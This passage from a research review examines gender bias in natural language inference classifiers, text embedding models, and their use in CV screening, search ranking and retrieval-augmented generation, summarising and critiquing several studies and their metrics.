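| RoBERTa, SNLI | 27.2 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 71.3% |
| BART, SNLI | 34.9 | 74.0% | 89.1% | 56.3% |
| BERT, MNLI | 24.1 | 69.8% | 95.2% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21.9 | 65.1% | 94.9% | 30.4% |
| BART, MNLI | 16.3 | 66.8% | 90.5% | 39.2% |

These figures can't show whether the models would have answered "neutral", because Sharma and colleagues discarded that label and rescaled the probabilities of the other two. If a model gives 0.98 to neutral, 0.015 to entailment and 0.005 to contradiction, the rescaled probability of entailment is 0.75. The hypotheses are also ambiguous. "This text speaks of a female profession" could mean that most nurses are women, which is true whatever the gender of the nurse on the bench.

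The wording of the hypothesis also affects the result. When Sharma and colleagues put the whole premise inside the hypothesis ("[premise] speaks of a female profession"), the six models chose the stereotypical gender 49% to 54% of the time on the same premises. The average gap remained between 12 and 23 points, so the gender word still affected their predictions, but no longer consistently in the direction of the stereotype.

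The last two columns of the table show that four of the six models usually gave "male" the higher probability even for female occupations. BERT trained on MNLI did so for about 95% of premises with male occupations and 60% of those with female ones. The 35-point difference is evidence that the model associates occupations with genders. The rest of its preference for "male" doesn't seem to depend on occupation.

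### A reaction to the gendered word itself

Dawkins (2021) isolated that tendency in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* by leaving out the occupation. The premise is "A person prepared a meal" and the hypothesis is "He prepared a meal" or "She prepared a meal". The correct label for both is neutral. A GloVe classifier trained on SNLI gave the "he" hypothesis a probability of 0.93 for entailment and 0.05 for neutral. For the "she" hypothesis, the probabilities were 0.24 and 0.69.

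The full test has 15,744 pairs, made from 1,968 premises and eight gendered words. The average probability of entailment was 0.88 for "he" and 0.31 for "she". The difference was smaller for nouns such as "man" and "lady", with averages of 0.20 for the male nouns and 0.04 for the female ones. Linguists call a form "marked" if it carries an extra feature that the plain form lacks. Dawkins's explanation is that the classifier treats male as the default for a person and female as an extra attribute that the premise would have to state.

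Bias-NLI results can reflect a general tendency to treat men as the default as well as stereotypes about occupations. Suppose a classifier gives "The accountant ate a bagel" a 0.20 probability of entailing "The man ate a bagel" and a 0.04 probability of entailing "The woman ate a bagel". If the probabilities are the same when the premise is "The person ate a bagel", the gap comes from treating men as the default, which is a gender bias but not a stereotype about accountants. A test of occupational stereotypes should therefore subtract the gap for "person" from the gap for each occupation.

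Occupations can also suggest gender indirectly. In another test, with 62,976 pairs, Dawkins kept the premise about a person and put one of 32 stereotyped occupations in the hypothesis. The average probability of the neutral label was 0.60 for stereotypically male occupations such as "engineer" and 0.74 for stereotypically female ones such as "nurse". Only one of 10,000 random divisions of the occupations produced a larger difference, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

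Making a model treat the genders equally didn't make it correct. Dawkins tried nine sets of debiased GloVe vectors. One was made with a method called INLP, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect gender. With the INLP vectors, the inference model gave "he" and "she" the same probability of entailment, 0.87, although neither sentence follows from the premise. All these results are for GloVe, but the preference for "male" in Sharma and colleagues' results suggests that later models have a similar default.

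### Biased answers and wrong answers

Counting non-neutral answers also mixes stereotypes with their reverse, such as the answer that a nurse's playing tennis contradicts a woman's playing tennis. To separate them, *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* combines all three labels in a score called NLI-CoAL:

bias = [ e_p + c_a + (1 − n_n) ] / 3.

Here e_p is the share of entailment answers when the gender matches the stereotype, as with a nurse and a woman, c_a is the share of contradiction answers when the gender goes against the stereotype, and n_n is the share of neutral answers for occupations without a clear stereotype. The English test has 5,420 pairs, built from 271 occupations and human-written photo captions.

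To check the measure, the researchers trained BERT on wrong labels. In some training sets all the wrong labels followed stereotypes, in others all reversed them, and nine more sets mixed the two. The NLI-CoAL score correlated almost perfectly with the share of stereotyped errors (0.999). The score based on neutral answers alone barely changed, with a correlation of −0.26.

They then trained five English models on ordinary SNLI data:

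| Model | Entailment, gender fits stereotype | Entailment, gender goes against it | Contradiction, fits | Contradiction, goes against it | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 84% | 6% | 8% | 64% | 0.725 |
| BERT, large | 64% | 1% | 4% | 75% | 0.649 |
| RoBERTa, large | 91% | 5% | 0% | 43% | 0.628 |
| BERT, base | 82% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa, base | 48% | 3% | 2% | 58% | 0.464 |

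The smaller BERT predicted entailment in 82% of pairs where the gender fitted the stereotype and in 4% where it didn't. This is the strongest evidence that entailment training can leave stereotypes in place, since random mistakes would not produce such a difference. A tendency to default to "man" might account for part of it, because these figures combine stereotypically male and female occupations. If most of the occupations were stereotypically male, "man" would usually be the stereotypical answer.

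The combined score is less reliable than the separate columns. A model that always answers "contradiction" gets 0 for the first term and 1 for each of the others, which gives it a bias score of 0.667, higher than the scores of four of these models. A large Chinese RoBERTa model came close to this. It answered "contradiction" for 94% of stereotypical pairs and 97% of anti-stereotypical ones, so it hardly distinguished them, but its bias score was 0.634.

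### Stereotypes in the training pairs

A classifier could acquire these associations from pretraining, the NLI data or both. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, examined what SNLI's crowd workers had added to the photo captions. They calculated the PMI between each caption word describing a group of people and the words in the hypotheses that workers wrote in response. They ignored words with fewer than five such co-occurrences and tested whether each association could be due to chance, correcting for the large number of comparisons.

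Captions about women were significantly associated with "gossip", "husbands" and "actresses" in the hypotheses. When Rudinger and colleagues analysed each label separately, "men" was associated with "workers" in entailed hypotheses and "engineers" in neutral ones, while "women" was associated with "smile" and "gossiping". One worker, given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as a sentence that might be true. Associations with race and nationality were generally weaker than those with gender, partly because many workers wrote contradictions by swapping the group in the caption for another.

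Stereotypes appeared strongest in the neutral hypotheses, perhaps because writers asked for something that "might be true" had the most room for assumptions. These pairs may be the least harmful for a classifier. For example, when a caption about women talking is paired with a hypothesis about gossip, the neutral label correctly teaches the classifier that the caption does not establish the hypothesis.

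Entailments and contradictions could teach a classifier stronger stereotypes. If a worker turns a caption about a nurse into "A woman is at work" and the pair is labeled entailment, the classifier learns that being a nurse implies being a woman. Contradictions can have the same effect even when they contain no stereotype. Workers often swapped "men" for "women", which correctly teaches a classifier that a sentence about a man doesn't describe a woman. If BERT already represents "nurse" as female, the classifier may apply the same rule to "nurse" and "man". That would explain why the models above often predicted "contradiction" when a gender went against the stereotype.

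The same pairs would affect supervised SimCSE differently. It doesn't train on neutral pairs, so it avoids many of the stereotyped sentences. Entailed hypotheses could still bring "nurse" closer to "woman", and gender-swapped contradictions, used as hard negatives, would push sentences about men and women apart. That could help explain why the supervised version is better at recognising gender but more biased about professions than the unsupervised one. Nobody appears to have tested this by retraining SimCSE without those contradictions.

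Balancing the data has had mixed results for classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of training sentences that mention occupations, the gap for BERT trained on MNLI fell from 24.1 to 14.6 points. It rose from 16.3 to 21.3 for BART and from 27.2 to 34.0 for RoBERTa trained on SNLI. They suspect that much of the bias in RoBERTa and BART comes from pretraining.

Using language models to write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. In GPT-4's sentences, "woman" was associated with "oven", "baking" and "dress", and "men" with "suits", "football" and "gym". Some associations didn't fit the stereotypes, such as the one between "woman" and "scientist" in the entailed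 hypotheses of both Llama 2 and Mistral.

They also trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 86% to 96% on the machine-written versions, although a model that ignores the premise should be right only about 33% of the time. Some single words predict the label. In GPT-4's data, for example, 85% of the uses of "person" were in entailed hypotheses and 82% of the uses of "his" were in neutral ones. A classifier trained on such data could choose a label based on a gendered word regardless of the premise, which is another possible cause of the errors Dawkins found.

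### Why Luo and Glass found so little bias

Luo and Glass's near-perfect fairness scores for professions, between 96 and 98, seem hard to square with these results. Part of the explanation is that the tests reward different answers. Here is how three of them score the same labels when the premise is about a nurse:

| Label for "woman" | Label for "man" | Fraction neutral | Luo and Glass, discrete | Biased answers under NLI-CoAL |
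|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 | Tie | 0 of 2 |
| Entailment | Entailment | 0 | Tie | 1 of 2 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 0.5 | Favours "woman" | 1 of 2 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 0 | Favours "woman" | 2 of 2 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 0 | Favours "man" | 0 of 2 |

If each tie counts as half a point, the answers in the second row score as perfectly fair on Luo and Glass's test and completely wrong on Bias-NLI.

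Ties can't explain everything, because the SNLI models in the NLI-CoAL study rarely gave both genders the same label. For BERT, entailment was 78 points more common when the gender fitted the stereotype, and each premise appears once with each gender. The labels must therefore favour the stereotype in at least 78% of comparisons. On Luo and Glass's scale, that would be a fairness score of at most 44, even with discrete scoring. For the large RoBERTa, the limit is 29. (Luo and Glass's own average could come out higher, because opposite stereotypes about different jobs partly cancel out in it.)

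The difference more likely comes from the test items. Bias-NLI and NLI-CoAL repeat the premise and replace only the occupation, as in "The nurse is playing tennis" and "The woman is playing tennis". This can lead a classifier to judge whether the two sentences describe the same person. Luo and Glass instead paired "The person is a nurse" with masculine and feminine roles, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Being a nurse does not suggest that someone is an aunt, so a classifier can easily give both roles the same label, even if it associates nurses with women.

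The training data may also have helped. Luo and Glass trained on MNLI, while Dev and colleagues, Dawkins and the NLI-CoAL researchers trained their English models on SNLI. On the 3,800 premises that were new to all their models, Sharma and colleagues found an average gap of 34 points after training on SNLI and 26 after training on MNLI. Rudinger and colleagues' word counts cover only SNLI, so they don't indicate whether MNLI contains fewer stereotypes.

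Model size is a less convincing explanation. Luo and Glass's models were several times larger than the BERT that Dev and colleagues tested, but in the NLI-CoAL results the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were more biased than the small ones.

Much of the conflict disappears with continuous scoring. For professions, Luo and Glass's BERT classifier then chose one gender's nouns about 66% of the time, and Sharma and colleagues' MNLI models chose the stereotypical gender 65% to 70% of the time. The percentages measure slightly different things, but both indicate a moderate bias in the models' probabilities. Luo and Glass released their classifiers, so running them on Bias-NLI and NLI-CoAL would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the test items.

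### Current language models

Large language models can answer NLI questions without special training. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested whether superficial cues still affect their answers. In the revised version, when the hypothesis mentioned a man, GPT-5.1 tended to answer "entailment" if the premise mentioned a male-dominated occupation and "contradiction" if it mentioned a female-dominated one. The older SNLI classifiers made the same kinds of errors. Sun and colleagues' explanation for the contradictions is similar to the gender-swap account above. The model infers that a nanny is a woman, so it treats a sentence about a man as describing someone else.

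GPT-5.1 was also influenced by similarity, which is directly relevant to Luo and Glass's contrast between similarity and logic. Sun and colleagues selected 3,000 MNLI pairs with very similar sentences, with a third of the pairs for each of the three labels. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them and "neutral" for 24.0%. For 3,000 pairs with low similarity, it answered "neutral" 44.0% of the time.

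They then combined five cues that all favour entailment, including a male-dominated occupation with the pronoun "he", in a benchmark of 6,000 items. Another 6,000 items each contain three of the five. These are the percentages of correct answers, with and without extended reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
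| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

The low scores on five cues are poor evidence of gender stereotyping. Four of the cues, such as a hypothesis shorter than the premise, have nothing to do with gender. The neutral items are also debatable. Their premises name someone like Alex, a constable, without giving a gender, and their hypotheses describe what "he" might do. Sun and colleagues count "entailment" as wrong because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Alex. All the hypotheses use "he", so the benchmark can't show whether "she" would have changed the answer.

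GPT-5.1's opposite tendencies for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations are better evidence, and they suggest that occupational stereotypes in inference persist in models much more capable than BERT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. These results do not test Luo and Glass's claim about training, because general-purpose language models learn mostly from predicting text and from human or automated feedback, and entailment labels are at most a small part of their training. The results do show that similarity and stereotypes can still affect a capable model's answer when it is asked for a logical judgement.

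## Bias in embedding models used for hiring, search and retrieval

Most of the tests described so far use short sentences such as "The person is a nurse". Employers and search engines embed whole CVs and web pages, then rank them by cosine similarity or train another model on the embeddings. Researchers have audited both kinds of system from the outside, and a few have altered the embedding model to see how the results change.

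### How much CV embeddings reveal about gender

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tests nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV combines a short biography with structured information, such as education and languages, and has two hiring scores, a fair one and one that the dataset's creators biased by gender. The researchers trained small neural networks on the biased score, because an employer's past decisions would normally contain such bias, and kept the fair score for evaluation.

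They first trained networks to predict gender from the embedded biography and the structured information. With the original biographies, accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5%. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered it to between 74.5% and 80.2%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. In both cases, gender was easiest to predict from the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. But the older word embeddings GloVe and fastText also reached about 98% on the original biographies, so an embedding can encode gender without contrastive training.

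The networks trained on hiring scores then ranked 4,800 test candidates. The reported percentages imply that the fair top 100 contains 49 men and 51 women, so we can count how many of them each network also put in its own top 100. The table gives the range over the nine embedding models. KL divergence measures how much the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

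| Biographies and training | Women found, of 51 | Men found, of 49 | Gender split of the top 100 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 18–24 | 44–48 | 81–19 to 75–25 | 0.163–0.273 |
| Original, adversarial | 25–35 | 42–47 | 74–26 to 59–41 | 0.034–0.160 |
| Scrubbed, ordinary | 31–36 | 38–42 | 60–40 to 52–48 | 0.012–0.031 |
| Scrubbed, adversarial | 32–38 | 41–45 | 61–39 to 53–47 | 0.015–0.048 |

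Adversarial training is meant to remove gender information while the network learns. A shared part of the network feeds two outputs, one for the hiring score and one for gender. The gender output learns to predict gender, but the shared part receives the opposite training signal, which makes gender harder to predict. On the original biographies, this narrowed the gap between men and women for all nine models, but scrubbing the text worked better. On scrubbed text, adversarial training narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four.

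Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide here because it measures agreement with the biased scores. With the original biographies and ordinary training, the network using GloVe had the lowest prediction error, 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also found the fewest of the best women, 18 of 51, because it had learned the bias in the scores most accurately.

This bias came from the scores rather than the embedding models, whose contribution was to let the networks work out who was a woman.

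### From encoding gender to discriminating

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) draws a precise distinction between encoding an applicant's gender and using it. The study used text-embedding-3-large to embed the CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. A simple linear model then predicted gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, where chance is 50%. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman.

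Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as correct, then added bias by raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained models on the altered scores without gender as a variable. To measure discrimination, they used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns and other gendered details, and compared the predictions for the two versions.

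If the embedding implies a probability π that the applicant is male, the best estimate of the added points is bπ − b(1 − π), or b(2π − 1). The predictions for the male and female versions therefore differ on average by

bias = baseline + 2b × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions),

where the baseline is the difference that a model would show if trained on the unaltered scores. The difference in π was 0.91, so the embeddings encoded gender almost completely. With b = 1, the second term adds 1.82 points in favour of men. With b = 0 it adds nothing, however well the embeddings encode gender.

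AUC is also an imprecise measure of how much bias a model can inherit. The open embedding model mxbai-embed-large-v1 had an AUC of 98.2%, almost as high as that of OpenAI's model, but its difference in π was only 0.67, so the same bias in the scores would add 1.34 points instead of 1.82.

The baseline can differ from zero, and here it was −0.64 points (±0.56), a slight preference for women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information that correlates with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. When they added more detail about the applicants, the bias almost disappeared. They propose that the same problem might explain why Amazon's experimental hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", which most accounts attribute to biased hiring records.

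For a linear model, the bias is the dot product s · α, where s is the average change in the embedding from the female to the male version and α holds the model's weights. Suppose changing the gender from female to male shifts a two-number embedding by (0.5, 0). A model with weights (0, 3) gives both versions the same score, even though the first number encodes gender. With weights (0.2, 3), the male version scores 0.1 higher.

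The same reasoning applies to search, with the query in place of the weights. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine of a query q with the male version of a document exceeds its cosine with the female version by q · (d_male − d_female). A model can therefore encode a document's gender and still rank both versions equally for "salary negotiation tips", as long as the query's embedding has no component along d_male − d_female. Comparing the two cosines shows whether this is the case, which a gender classifier can't do.

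Removing gendered details from the applications before embedding them lowered the AUC only to 81.3%, about as incomplete a result as with the synthetic CVs. After this removal, the male and female versions of an application are identical, so comparing them can't detect the bias that remains. A model trained on biased scores could still use subtler differences between men's and women's applications.

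Isley and colleagues used a language model to extract 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, and replaced the embeddings with these. Gender was harder to predict from the measures (AUC 61.7%), and the models treated the male and female versions almost identically even when b was 2.5. With ordinary embeddings, that much bias left almost no women in the top 20% of applicants. The measures were less effective when the researchers biased the scores towards economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. The models still treated the male and female versions alike, but as the bias grew, the applicants they selected had lower original scores.

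### Ranking CVs by similarity

Ranking CVs by their similarity to a job description uses no past hiring scores that could introduce bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested several large embedding models in a simulation that treated candidate selection as document retrieval. Their 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, reports significant gender and racial discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. Separate averages for gender and race can hide this kind of disadvantage. If a system ranked Black men low but treated white men, white women and Black women alike, only the Black men would lower the average for men.

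Language models that write an answer instead of returning an embedding show a different pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often 13 such models answer yes for otherwise matched male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant difference. The paper suggests that alignment training may have shifted the newer models towards women and minority candidates. An employer therefore can't use a chatbot's answers to infer how an embedding model will rank CVs, even if both come from the same company.

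### Associations with professions

Embedding models also differ from each other. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, measured how strongly nine models associated occupations with "woman" rather than "man", and with "girl" rather than "boy". These are their results for seven of the models, where positive scores mean a stronger association with the female words:

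| Model | Most female | Most male | Approximate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI voyage-01 | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| AI21 embed v1 | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Amazon Titan v1 | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| Cohere English v3.0 | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper | up to 0.20 |
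| DistilBERT trained for search | housekeeper, nurse | philosopher, janitor, magician | −0.20 to 0.50 |
| BERT, large | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor | −0.20 to above 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none | all positive, some above 0.20 |

The models often associated caring and domestic jobs more with female words and leadership more with male words, but Llama 2 and OpenAI's ada-002 both associated "CEO" more with the female words. The result could also depend on the choice of gendered words. Cohere's model placed "accountant" and "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

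Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models, such as Voyage AI's, are less biased than others because their scores span a smaller range. If the scores are differences in cosine similarity, as seems likely, a smaller range doesn't show less bias. All of a model's cosines can differ much less from one another because it was trained at another temperature or because its embeddings lie in a narrower cone. The effect on ranking depends on how large the gender difference is relative to the difference between relevant and irrelevant documents. Suppose a relevant CV typically scores 0.03 higher than an irrelevant one in one model and 0.60 higher in another. A gender difference of 0.02 in the first model would then affect ranking more than one of 0.20 in the second.

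The table includes two general language models, BERT and Llama 2, and five embedding models. Some of the strongest associations in BERT and Llama 2 make little sense as stereotypes, such as Llama 2's association of construction workers with women. The embedding models' strongest associations are closer to common stereotypes. This fits the idea that contrastive training makes stereotypes from pretraining easier to detect with cosine similarity, but the models also differ in size and training text, which could also explain the result.

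### When names outweigh meaning

A name often indicates gender and ethnic origin, so audits of hiring commonly send out the same CV under different names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, examined how much names affect embeddings in general. One example compares three stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second has the same plot in different words, but the man is called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 gave a higher cosine to the two stories about Alejandro than to the two with the same plot. One model, trained to match questions with answers, gave 0.907 to the pair with the same name and 0.579 to the pair with the same plot. Only Google's Gemini model scored the pair with the same plot higher, at 0.864 against 0.848.

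The researchers then wrote ten sets of three texts on this pattern and measured how well cosine similarity separated texts with the same meaning from texts with the same names. The AUC was between 0.07 and 0.36 for 13 of the models, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.71 for Gemini. When all three texts in a set used the same names, the AUC rose to at least 0.92 for every model, and deleting the names had a similar effect. The models therefore represent the plot well enough, but a shared name can outweigh it.

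There are only ten sets, and the researchers wrote them so that names and meaning would conflict. They also replaced the people and countries in film summaries with random ones, and the average cosine similarity between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Manchanda and Shivaswamy argue that it should be close to 1, but that is too strict for many uses, since someone searching for a film set in Belgium doesn't want one set in France. They acknowledge that deleting names is unsuitable when identity matters. On another task, scoring machine-written summaries, deletion improved the rank correlation with human ratings for 13 models but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.322 for Voyage AI's model.

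Names are usually rare and specific words, so this result is consistent with Kurita and colleagues' finding that contrastive encoders give more weight to informative words. The texts test whether two names match, not whether a model favours one kind of name, so the result does not show prejudice towards any group. A job advertisement rarely contains the applicant's name, so there is normally no name to match. But if changing a name moves a CV's embedding this far, it could also move the CV closer to the advertisement or further from it.

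### Tracing gender through a search model

None of these audits shows where in a model the effect of a gendered word arises. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies the internal workings of five bi-encoders trained for search. It uses 118 queries that do not specify a gender, such as "career opportunities nurse". Each query has a relevant and an irrelevant document, and each document has three versions. The versions of one document explain why nursing is a great career choice for women, for men and for "you".

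Many documents scored about the same in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version usually scored highest, and the male version usually scored higher than the female one.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Chen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the lower-scoring and the higher-scoring version of a document through the encoder and saved the activations, the numbers computed at each layer for each token. They then ran the lower-scoring version again, replaced one set of activations with the corresponding set from the other run, and recorded how far the score rose. They measured the effect as

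effect = (s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²).

They say a value of 1 means that the patch accounts for the whole difference. But under this formula, a patch that closes the whole gap gives 0.45 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 3. A small effect can therefore come from a small gap or an unimportant component.

Patching the gendered word had an effect from the first layer onwards, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal originates in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any processing. The experiment's design nearly guarantees this conclusion, because the two versions differ only in their gendered words and any difference in score has to start there. The result doesn't show whether those vectors acquired their associations in pretraining or during training for search.

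The later layers are more informative. The researchers traced the signal to a few attention heads, components that pass information from one token position to another. In the DistilBERT models, two heads in the last of the six layers had the strongest effects. In MiniLM, the signal was spread over more heads. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages reduced the differences between versions, which confirms that the heads help cause them.

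The same heads also affect how well a document matches a query. For some of the documents with the largest gaps between neutral and gendered versions, replacing the heads' outputs did not narrow the gap. In these cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral version scored higher partly because it shared a word with the query. The heads also paid more attention to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. A bi-encoder embeds a document without access to the query, so the heads can't compare the two texts. They probably carry forward words that tend to matter in searches, including gendered words.

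Chen and colleagues then tried to steer the models without retraining them. They calculated the average difference between the activations for male and female versions, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result to the activations while the model processed a document. Steering the late attention heads shifted the preference towards the female versions at 5 and towards the male versions at −5.

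The method reduced the difference between the versions in both directions when applied to the input embeddings. The researchers could not tell whether this was real neutralisation or noise. Noise is plausible because the method adds the same vector to "men" and "women", and a large enough vector would mask the difference between them.

The reported results show how steering changed the scores and how often each version came out ahead, but not whether searches still found the right documents. Steering could have affected this because the steered heads also carry information about relevance.

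### Bias from the documents

A search engine can return gender-imbalanced results even if its ranking method has learned no stereotypes. In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "she" and "he" in the results for 1,765 queries that mention no gender. On one measure, the average imbalance in the top ten results was 0.062 for BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and 0.064 for the researchers' neural ranker. BM25 contains no trained embeddings, so its imbalance must come from the documents and how their words match the queries.

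The neural ranker represents each word as a weighted mixture of vectors for different aspects of its meaning. Halving the weight of the two aspects that best separated words like "he" and "she" lowered the imbalance from 0.064 to 0.053, below BM25's. NDCG, the standard measure of ranking quality, dropped only from 0.402 to 0.395. A model can therefore partly offset an imbalance in the documents it ranks.

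### From the embedding model to a chatbot's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model (the embedder) picks a document from a collection for a language model to consult before answering. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) changed the embedder's bias and measured the effect on the answers.

Each test question, such as one asking for a famous athlete who has broken multiple records, could be answered correctly by naming either a man or a woman. Bias is the share of documents or answers about women minus the share about men, so −1 means only men and 1 means only women. Six language models answering without a document scored between −0.51 and −0.67. The original embedder, GTE-base, scored −0.25 on its top result for each question.

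Kim and colleagues fine-tuned this embedder with a contrastive loss similar to SimCSE's, using documents about women as positives and documents about men as negatives. They produced 60 embedders for gender and another 60 for political views by varying the learning rate, the length of training and the parts of the model they changed. On a small validation collection, the gender bias rose from −0.52, a preference for men, to as high as 1.00, a preference for women. This type of loss usually preserves an embedder's preference for men, but can completely reverse it when the training pairs favour women.

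They then connected 20 of the gender embedders to each of the six language models. The bias of the answers rose in a straight line with that of the embedder:

R = s × E + L + ε,

where R is the bias of the answers, E that of the embedder and L that of the language model without a document. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the retrieved documents affect the answers, and ε covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are.

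An unbiased embedder (E = 0) leaves the answers close to the language model's own bias, so balanced answers require an embedder biased in the opposite direction. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the best embedder had a bias of 0.32, meaning that the share of retrieved documents about women exceeded the share about men by 32 percentage points. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a model almost 4,000 times its size.

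The reported figures also show that ε is more than random noise. Llama 405B's answers had a bias of −0.64 with the original embedder (E = −0.25) and 0 at E = 0.32. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 1.12 and gives a bias of −0.36 for an unbiased embedder (E = 0). Llama 405B's own bias is −0.57, so ε must be about 0.21. The same calculation for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Gemma 27B gives −0.31 to −0.37, compared with −0.51 to −0.61 for the language models alone. Reading a document apparently weakens a model's preference for men, even when the documents are balanced.

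Reversing the embedder's bias barely affected ordinary search. The best embedders scored 0.519 to 0.528 on a set of retrieval tasks, compared with 0.526 for the original. Choosing at random among the top three or eight documents did not reduce the bias, because most of those documents were also about men.

The right amount of reverse bias depends on the rest of the system. For political questions, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), the best embedder's bias ranged from −0.22 for Gemma 27B to 0.53 for Mistral. No embedder could balance Qwen 2 7B's answers, because the model had a strong political bias and the documents hardly affected it. Developers would therefore need to test an embedder together with the language model it will serve.

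This is some of the best evidence that an embedder's bias affects what users see. Earlier research on word embeddings found only weak links between bias test scores and bias in applications, but here the researchers tested the embedder on the same questions the application had to answer. Their measure covers how often each gender appears but not stereotypes. An embedder could retrieve equal numbers of men and women overall while returning men for questions about physics and women for questions about dance.

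### Comparisons with a pretrained base

To isolate the effect of contrastive training, a study has to compare an embedding model with the language model it started from. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys included one such pair without comparing the two. MPNet is a pretrained language model, and all-mpnet-base-v2 is a version trained further on sentence pairs with a contrastive loss. These are their results with ordinary training:

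| Measure | MPNet | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy, original biographies | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Gender accuracy, scrubbed biographies | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Best women found, original | 19 of 51 | 21 of 51 |
| Best men found, original | 45 of 49 | 44 of 49 |
| Best women found, scrubbed | 34 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| Best men found, scrubbed | 40 of 49 | 39 of 49 |

Contrastive training made gender slightly harder to predict and barely changed who reached the top 100. The differences amount to one or two people, and the study reports only one final test for each model, so they could easily be due to chance.

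This result counts against the idea that contrastive training adds much gender information, but it is little evidence for or against Luo and Glass's claim, which concerns similarity scores. The hiring networks could learn to use gender information wherever the embedding stored it, whereas cosine similarity is a fixed formula. Contrastive training could therefore have changed the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "woman" without changing any figure in the table.

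The search models that Chen and colleagues examined provide more indirect evidence. In all three DistilBERT models and in the BERT model, the main attention heads in the last layer were numbers 3 and 11. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the same two would be unlikely to recur by chance in four separately trained search models. DistilBERT's developers built it from layers of BERT, so these heads probably come from pretraining. If so, training for search used a route that already existed in the model. Applying the same method to the pretrained BERT and DistilBERT would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not do so.

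Kim and colleagues compared embedders before and after fine-tuning, but their starting point, GTE-base, had already been trained contrastively. Their experiment therefore shows how fine-tuning on different pairs can change an existing embedder, but it doesn't show how the original contrastive training changed the underlying language model.

None of these three studies, nor those by Isley and colleagues, Rakivnenko and colleagues, and Manchanda and Shivaswamy, includes an entailment classifier, so they can't show whether a model trained on entailment labels would rank CVs or documents more fairly. Researchers could begin to test this with a small experiment. They could use an embedding model to rank the male and female versions of the search documents by cosine similarity, then re-rank the same short list with an entailment classifier built on the same pretrained model.
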